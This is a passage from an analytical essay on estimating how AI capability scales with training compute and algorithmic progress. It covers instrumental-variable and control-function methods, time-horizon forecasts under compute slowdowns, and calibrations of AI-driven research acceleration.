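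Forethought also considers it likely that reinforcement learning works better at scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. Some innovations may work less well at scale, since one study it cites finds that filtering the training text helps small training runs but eventually harms large ones.

Comparisons within a model family give a meaningful slope even when algorithmic gains depend on scale, because all the models share one recipe. But an estimate of algorithmic progress based on that slope is relative to the family's recipe. Using an older family with a flatter slope would give a faster rate of progress for the same frontier trend.

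### How far small experiments reach

Experiments avoid selection bias, but their results have to be extrapolated to larger scales. As Epoch AI points out, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and the Transformer runs less than 10¹⁸, while the results extend to about 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the extrapolation matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding fixed the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain, 3,360-fold in their main estimate, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Most of the gain still came from the two scale-dependent changes, so that finding is much firmer than the estimate of the total.

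The exponents have statistical errors of at most 0.001, but Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning to be a larger source of error. For example, they lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and made no comparable effort for LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage at large scale.

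Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether designs differ in slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which Transformers had a steeper slope than LSTMs, but also one that found little difference between pure Transformers and hybrids with LSTM components.

The LessWrong post also objects that some of the gains Gundlach and colleagues report must be too large if the innovations they left out matter. They omitted several, including those that let models handle long texts, yet the total in their first version was within a factor of about 3 of Ho and colleagues' total of 22,000. Their revised total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, so the omitted innovations could explain more of the difference. Better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test, could also explain some of it. Gains from post-training would be additional to the 22,000 because Ho and colleagues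 studied only pre-training.

Experiments that measure loss are also less useful for estimating γ in benchmark points. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* instead scores models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, but the results then depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a text collection that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, scored worse than models trained on an older collection of ordinary web pages. The experimenters suspect that such specialised text does little to improve scores on general questions in English.

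Their joint rate of 1.57-fold a year is also well below the 2.8-fold that Ho and colleagues estimated. The experimenters attribute the gap partly to scale, since some innovations may only help in runs larger than theirs. Selection bias in Ho and colleagues' data is another possible reason. Distinguishing between the two would require training a model with an old recipe at modern scale, which only a few companies can afford.

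### Accidents in the supply of compute

Economists who cannot run an experiment often look for an instrument, a variable that shifts the input for reasons unrelated to hidden productivity. An instrument Z for compute has to meet two conditions. It must change the amount of training compute (relevance), and it must have no other connection with capability (exclusion). The instrumental estimate is the covariance of Z with the score divided by the covariance of Z with log compute. In the working model it approaches

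estimated γ = γ(1 + cov(Z, u)/cov(Z, ln C))

so it is correct if Z has no correlation with hidden efficiency.

Suppose a shipping problem halves the compute of some of Alder's training runs. In the invented example, where tenfold compute adds 10 points, the affected models score 3.0 points lower. Dividing 3.0 by the lost 0.30 orders of magnitude gives the correct slope of 10. But if Alder's engineers respond to the shortage by making the recipe 20% more efficient, the models lose only 2.2 points and the estimated slope is 7.4. The smaller the change in compute, the more such a response distorts the estimate.

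Export controls on chips are the most obvious candidate for a source of independent variation in compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it did not base the restrictions on the quality of any one developer's algorithms. An analyst could compare how Chinese and American models changed after that date. The controls probably meet the relevance condition, which requires that they affect developers' compute, although stockpiled chips and rented foreign data centres weaken this effect.

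Exclusion is much harder to defend. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800 chips, a version with slower chip-to-chip connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and adapted its training software to those connections. If scarcity pushed DeepSeek towards more efficient methods, the controls raised u while lowering C, and the estimated slope would be too low. Chinese developers may also have learned more from the outputs of American models because they had fewer chips. Nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have done with unlimited chips, so any figure for the size of this effect is a guess.

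Losing compute could also make a developer's algorithms worse. Forethought argues that large training runs make scale-dependent innovations easier to find, because a new method's advantage becomes large enough to notice even if the first implementation is poor. A developer with fewer chips would overlook some of these innovations, and the instrumental estimate would be too high. Since the two effects bias the estimate in opposite directions, export controls do not give a reliable upper or lower bound on γ.

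Delivery delays have the advantage that they can come as a surprise after the developer has settled on a recipe. But if a developer whose chips arrive three months late trains three months later with the same amount of compute, the delay fails the relevance condition and also gives the researchers time to improve the recipe. A breakdown that ends a training run early reduces compute, but it also leaves the learning-rate schedule unfinished, as in Kaplan and colleagues' shorter runs, and this would make the estimated slope too steep.

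A worldwide fall in chip prices is hard to use as a source of independent variation in compute because it reaches all developers at about the same time, so its effect can't be distinguished from that of shared algorithmic progress. Price differences between developers would be more useful, but promising companies can negotiate better contracts. Cheaper compute also lets developers run more experiments, which improve their algorithms.

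Even an accident that changed compute independently of everything else would have to affect many models to give a precise estimate. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude, twice the effect of halving compute. If that spread is the only source of noise, an analyst would need about 70 models with halved compute to estimate the slope with a standard error of 25%.

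None of the estimates of γ described so far uses an instrument for compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses one with data on AI developers, but it estimates how easily research staff can replace compute, not how capability responds to training compute.

### Inferring efficiency from other choices

An analyst can also try to infer a developer's hidden efficiency from its behaviour. Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes introduced this approach in a 1996 study of American telecommunications equipment makers. They assumed that among plants with the same capital, the more productive ones invest more. Investment then indicates productivity, so a regression can control for productivity by including a flexible function of investment and capital, which economists call a control function. Olley and Pakes also corrected for plant closures, which create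 a problem much like that of models that developers never release.

Daniel Ackerberg, Kevin Caves and Garth Frazer identified a flaw in this method in 2015. If managers use the same information to decide how many workers to hire as they use for their other choices, then productivity and capital determine the number of workers. Once the regression controls for both, labour has no independent variation left from which to estimate its effect. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer proposed using the first regression only to remove noise, then using the timing of decisions to estimate the effects of the inputs.

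Applied to AI, their method could use a developer's spending on experiments as the revealing choice. The analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Predict each model's score from training compute, spending on experiments and the date, to remove noise in the tests.
2. Pick a trial value of γ and calculate the implied efficiency, ln A = predicted score/γ − ln C.
3. Predict each developer's efficiency from its efficiency a year earlier. What remains is the surprise.
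4. Adjust γ until the surprises have no correlation with compute that the developer had committed itself to before they occurred, for instance through chip orders.

If the trial value is too low, step 2 attributes some of the effect of compute to algorithms, and the surprises will tend to be larger for developers that ordered more chips. The procedure relies on the assumption that developers could not foresee the surprises when they placed their orders. This assumption is more plausible for an order placed two years ahead than for the size of the final training run, which a developer can choose after seeing the results of its small experiments.

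The method also requires that better algorithms always lead to more spending on experiments when compute and the date are the same. A company that is behind may spend more because its algorithms are worse. Companies also differ in their access to money and chips, so two companies can spend the same amount even though their algorithms differ in quality.

Developers would have to disclose much more than they do now. For each model, the analyst would need the compute used in the final training run and the date when the developer settled on the recipe. For each developer and year, the analyst would also need spending on experiments, the number of research staff, and chip orders with their dates. Results for unreleased models would also help.

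### A panel of four developers

Whitfill and Wu assembled the closest existing substitute, with 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They could not find each company's research compute, so they estimated it from training compute. The Information, a news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. Because the estimates are a fixed fraction of training compute, they add no information to it and could not serve as the revealing choice in a control function.

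They wanted to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, which is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds research back. This matters for the exclusion condition because, if compute and staff are complements, a company that loses chips cannot easily keep its algorithms improving by hiring more researchers.

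Research depends on the amount of compute in one version of their model, and on how many experiments close to frontier size that compute is enough to run in the other. The table shows the elasticity under each version, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | Observations | Amount of compute | Experiments near frontier size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
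| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The two versions give opposite answers to the main question. A negative elasticity is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, although most of the negative estimates are close enough to zero that chance could explain them. Calculating compute prices differently moves the first estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones.

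The fixed ratio of research to training compute also affects the second version more than the table suggests. That version regresses the ratio of research compute to staff on relative prices and training compute. Because research compute is always a third of training compute, training compute in effect appears on both sides of the equation. The estimate of −0.10 therefore depends only on how the number of staff varied with prices at a given level of training compute. This overlap also partly explains the high R² of 0.98.

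The instrument is local wages for skilled workers, which affect what a company pays its researchers. Whitfill and Wu argue that wages in a city do not change how AI research works. But wages, compute and algorithms all grew over the decade, and large AI companies may push up local pay. In the second version, the instrument is also slightly too weak, with an F-statistic of 9.9 against the usual rule of thumb of at least 10.

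Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are poor and cover few companies, and that hidden causes may affect both prices and choices. With only four companies, the standard errors are probably also too small. Estimating γ from a panel like this would be even harder, because one would also have to estimate hidden efficiency from the same 27 observations.

### How strong would the hidden correlation have to be?

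Without an instrument or a control function, an analyst can still calculate how large c would have to be to overturn a result. The bias formula gives the true values that correspond to any assumed c/s²:

true γ = estimated γ/(1 + c/s²)

true g_A = (estimated g_A + g_C)(1 + c/s²) − g_C

The next table shows the results of these formulas for Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute and their shared progress of about 3.5-fold a year, assuming that compute grew 4.5-fold a year. The last two columns show the correlation between hidden efficiency and compute that would produce each c/s². The first of these uses the full spreads of efficiency and compute in their data. The second assumes that developer and period effects remove three quarters of the variance in log compute and none of the variance in efficiency.

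| Assumed c/s² | True slope | True progress per year | Correlation needed, full spread | Correlation needed, reduced spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1.32 | 1.2× | −0.63 | −0.31 |
| −0.2 | 0.99 | 2.0× | −0.31 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 3.5× | 0 | 0 |
| +0.2 | 0.66 | 6.1× | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| +0.4 | 0.56 | 10.5× | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| +1 | 0.39 | 55× | impossible | 0.79 |

The slope estimate is fairly robust. The correlation would have to be 0.79 with the reduced spread for the true slope to be half the estimate, and with the full spread no correlation would be strong enough to halve it. The estimated rate of progress is far more fragile, since a correlation of about 0.3 could mean that algorithms actually improve 10-fold a year or hardly at all, depending on its sign.

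The *Rosetta Stone* regression with release dates gives some idea of which rows are plausible. Its slope was about a quarter below the family average. If selection caused the whole difference, c/s² would be about −0.27. With that value, Mertens and colleagues' slope would rise from 0.79 to 1.1, and their estimate of progress would fall from 3.5-fold to 1.7-fold a year. But the difference is uncertain enough that c/s² could also be zero.

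## What the errors do to forecasts

An analyst can forecast capability by extending past growth without knowing the compute elasticity, γ. Capability rises by γ(g_C + g_A) a year, where g_C and g_A are the growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both rates stay the same, how the analyst divides the total between compute and algorithms doesn't affect the forecast, because an overestimate of γ comes with an underestimate of g_A and the two errors cancel. The errors no longer cancel if one input slows down and the other does not.

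### The compute-slowdown forecast

Whitfill and colleagues predict the time horizon from OpenAI's spending plans. They combine the working model, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the capability score, with an equation for how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−φ) × E^μ

Here E is experimental compute, which developers use to test ideas. The exponent μ measures how much extra experiments help, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The growth rate of A is then proportional to E^μ/A^φ. It stays constant only if φ times the growth of ln A equals μ times the growth of ln E, so in the long run

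g_A = r × g_E, with r = μ/φ

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at recent growth rates, algorithmic progress moves halfway to this value within months. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, the logarithm of the time horizon grows each year by

γ(1 + r)g

Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute. Dividing past horizon growth by past compute growth gives γ(1 + r), so the forecast doesn't need separate estimates of γ and r. Whitfill and colleagues multiply this ratio by the expected growth in compute. They use the slopes from the Llama and Qwen families only to help check that γ is roughly constant.

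They estimated OpenAI's research and development compute for 2018 to 2025 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's figures, and found that it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon. For later years, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by The Information. Under these projections, compute growth stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then slows.

On this path, AI agents reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it about seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer because more of the required growth happens after the slowdown. For example, if growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone that was one year away takes three years, a delay of two, while one that was three years away takes nine, a delay of six.

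### When the elasticity matters

The assumption that only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress is convenient but debatable. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, giving them a weight of 0.67 and compute a weight of 0.33, and assume that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

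For that calculation they took r = 0.95 from a separate estimate. With staff included, this value implies algorithmic progress of about 2× a year, less than their estimate of 3.5×. The next table instead uses a value of r fitted to a seven-month doubling time and compute growth of 3.9× a year, the rates behind the 3.5× estimate. It shows how much horizon growth falls when compute growth halves.

| γ (log horizon per e-fold of compute) | All compute slows, only compute drives algorithms | All compute slows, staff keeps growing | Only training compute slows |
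|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 50% | 38% | 20% |
| 0.454 | 50% | 40% | 26% |
| 0.55 | 50% | 42% | 31% |

The elasticity has no effect in the first case and little in the second. It matters most when only training compute slows, because algorithms then improve as before and γ determines how much growth is lost. This could happen if a developer moved chips from final training runs to experiments.

An elasticity that changes with compute is a bigger problem for forecasts than one that is consistently too high. When Whitfill and colleagues let γ fall as compute rises, which the evidence from model families weakly supports, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. They therefore regard their main delays as lower bounds if returns diminish and as upper bounds if returns increase. The seven-year figure is fragile because errors in the compute figures of large models can also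 make γ appear to fall.

### Has the baseline held up?

The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3× a year. Later data suggest faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's 2026 update, puts recent growth at about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024.

Some of the change in measured capability comes from the measurement itself. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions raise the ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to GPT-4's by a factor of 2.4 or 3.6, depending on the GPT-4 version, even though the models did not change.

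The baseline affects the delay more than γ does. At 10× a year, three and a half years of growth on the old trend takes less than two. Counting from late 2025, the one-month milestone would arrive in the second half of 2027, before the expected slowdown, so there would be no delay. According to the post, growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute, so this calculation may be too optimistic.

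The estimated growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than their estimated level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift all the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that large would move the forecast date of a milestone by about eight months on the old trend, or by about two years if growth had fallen to a third of its old rate.

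A constant elasticity also requires every doubling of the time horizon to take about the same increase in capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this with results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend from 2019 to 2025 passed through the easier range, so its ratio of horizon growth to compute growth may be too high for longer tasks.

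Nobody can yet check the one-month prediction directly. A month of work is about 170 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were increasingly hard to measure.

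Data from real work suggest a much lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So even in October, agents failed more than half the time on tasks much shorter than 16 hours.

However, the growth was fast. The gap between the two groups of tasks suggests that doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6. Both success rates rose by 1.0 to 1.3 log-odds, equivalent to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, which is close to the 10× trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is more sceptical, concluding from OpenAI's data that the time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Growth may differ between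 the two success levels, and four months is a short period.

### The self-improvement calibration

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could speed up AI research so much that progress would keep accelerating even with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. On the ECI scale, their condition is

(g_A/g_R) × x × γ > 1

where g_R is the yearly growth of the logarithm of research effort, which combines researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI research agents. The variable x is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point.

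The condition describes a loop. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds 0.01γ ECI points, and each point raises research effort by the proportion x. Algorithms eventually improve by g_A/g_R times the total proportional increase in effort. Progress accelerates if this improvement is larger than the initial 1%.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so g_A/g_R is 1. With γ = 6.5, x must exceed 1/6.5, which means each ECI point must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

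Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current value of x from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. There was no clear evidence of any gain in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, so they put x at (ln 4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger. Two of them call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note (2026).

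The value of 6.5 comes from regressing ECI scores on log compute across models. That slope also includes the effect of algorithmic progress, and it is well above the family average of about 4. If algorithms still improve 3× a year, replacing 6.5 with 5 raises the threshold from 15% to 20%, which makes acceleration look less likely.

But γ and g_A are not independent. If the ECI rises by G points a year, then γg_A = G − γg_C, and the threshold becomes

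x = g_R/(G − γg_C)

A lower γ now reduces the threshold, because algorithms must account for more of the observed growth. The table is based on assumed annual growth of 15 points in the ECI, a factor of 4.5 in compute and a factor of 3 in research effort.

| γ (ECI points per e-fold) | Points a year from algorithms | Threshold consistent with observed growth | Threshold with algorithmic progress fixed at 3× |
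|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 5.2 | 21% | 15% |
| 5 | 7.5 | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 9.0 | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 10.5 | 10% | 33% |

The published inputs are slightly inconsistent. With compute growing 4.5× a year, an elasticity of 6.5 and algorithmic progress of 3× would raise the ECI by 16.9 points a year instead of 15. This inconsistency and the overestimate of γ partly offset each other, so the published threshold of 15% happens to equal the threshold that consistent inputs would give for γ = 5.

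Other published inputs would have given a worse result. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of 10× a year for algorithmic progress across all stages of training. Combined with γ = 6.5, it gives a threshold of 7%, below the current estimate of 9%, so self-sustaining acceleration would appear to have begun. However, this pair implies ECI growth of 25 points a year, which is more than observed. With 10× progress, an elasticity of 3.9 fits the observed growth and gives a threshold of 12%.

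The conclusion that 9% is too low holds for any γ above about 1.5, so bias in the elasticity is unlikely to overturn it. How far 9% falls short is much less certain. With the newer growth figures of 14 points and 5×, the threshold would be 31% for γ = 6.5 and 15% for γ = 4. It would be even higher if new algorithms help less when compute stays fixed, as the evidence on scale-dependent progress suggests.

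Growth in research effort may affect the forecasts more than γ does. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort grew 5× a year instead of 3×, every consistent threshold in the table would rise by almost half.

The 9% estimate relies on engineers' own reports, and newer surveys give conflicting results. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes results from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort also doubled, x would exceed 15% as long as the newer model was less than about 4.5 ECI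 points better than Mythos 5.

Research effort probably rises less than staff productivity, because experiments still need compute. At OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If the remaining 60% with agents would produce just as much as the full team without them, agents multiply the remaining staff's output by about 1.7, well below the fourfold gain in the calibration. Spread over 16 ECI points, a 1.7-fold gain would be only about 3% per point.

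### Acceleration without faster growth in training compute

METR's assessment also tests whether capability growth is proportional to compute growth. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experimental compute would have to explain all of the acceleration. With γ = 0.454 and the growth rates used for their forecast, it would have had to grow nearly 50-fold a year instead of about fourfold. The figure would be about 30-fold with γ = 0.35 and 100-fold with γ = 0.55. These rates come from other developers' models, but they are so high that experimental compute alone probably doesn't explain the acceleration.

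METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Using a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli lowers the estimate of AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half.

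This is another case of two causes growing together, and how much each contributed to the acceleration affects what would happen if Anthropic's supply of chips stopped growing. If Tadepalli is right, much more of the acceleration would disappear than if METR is right. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
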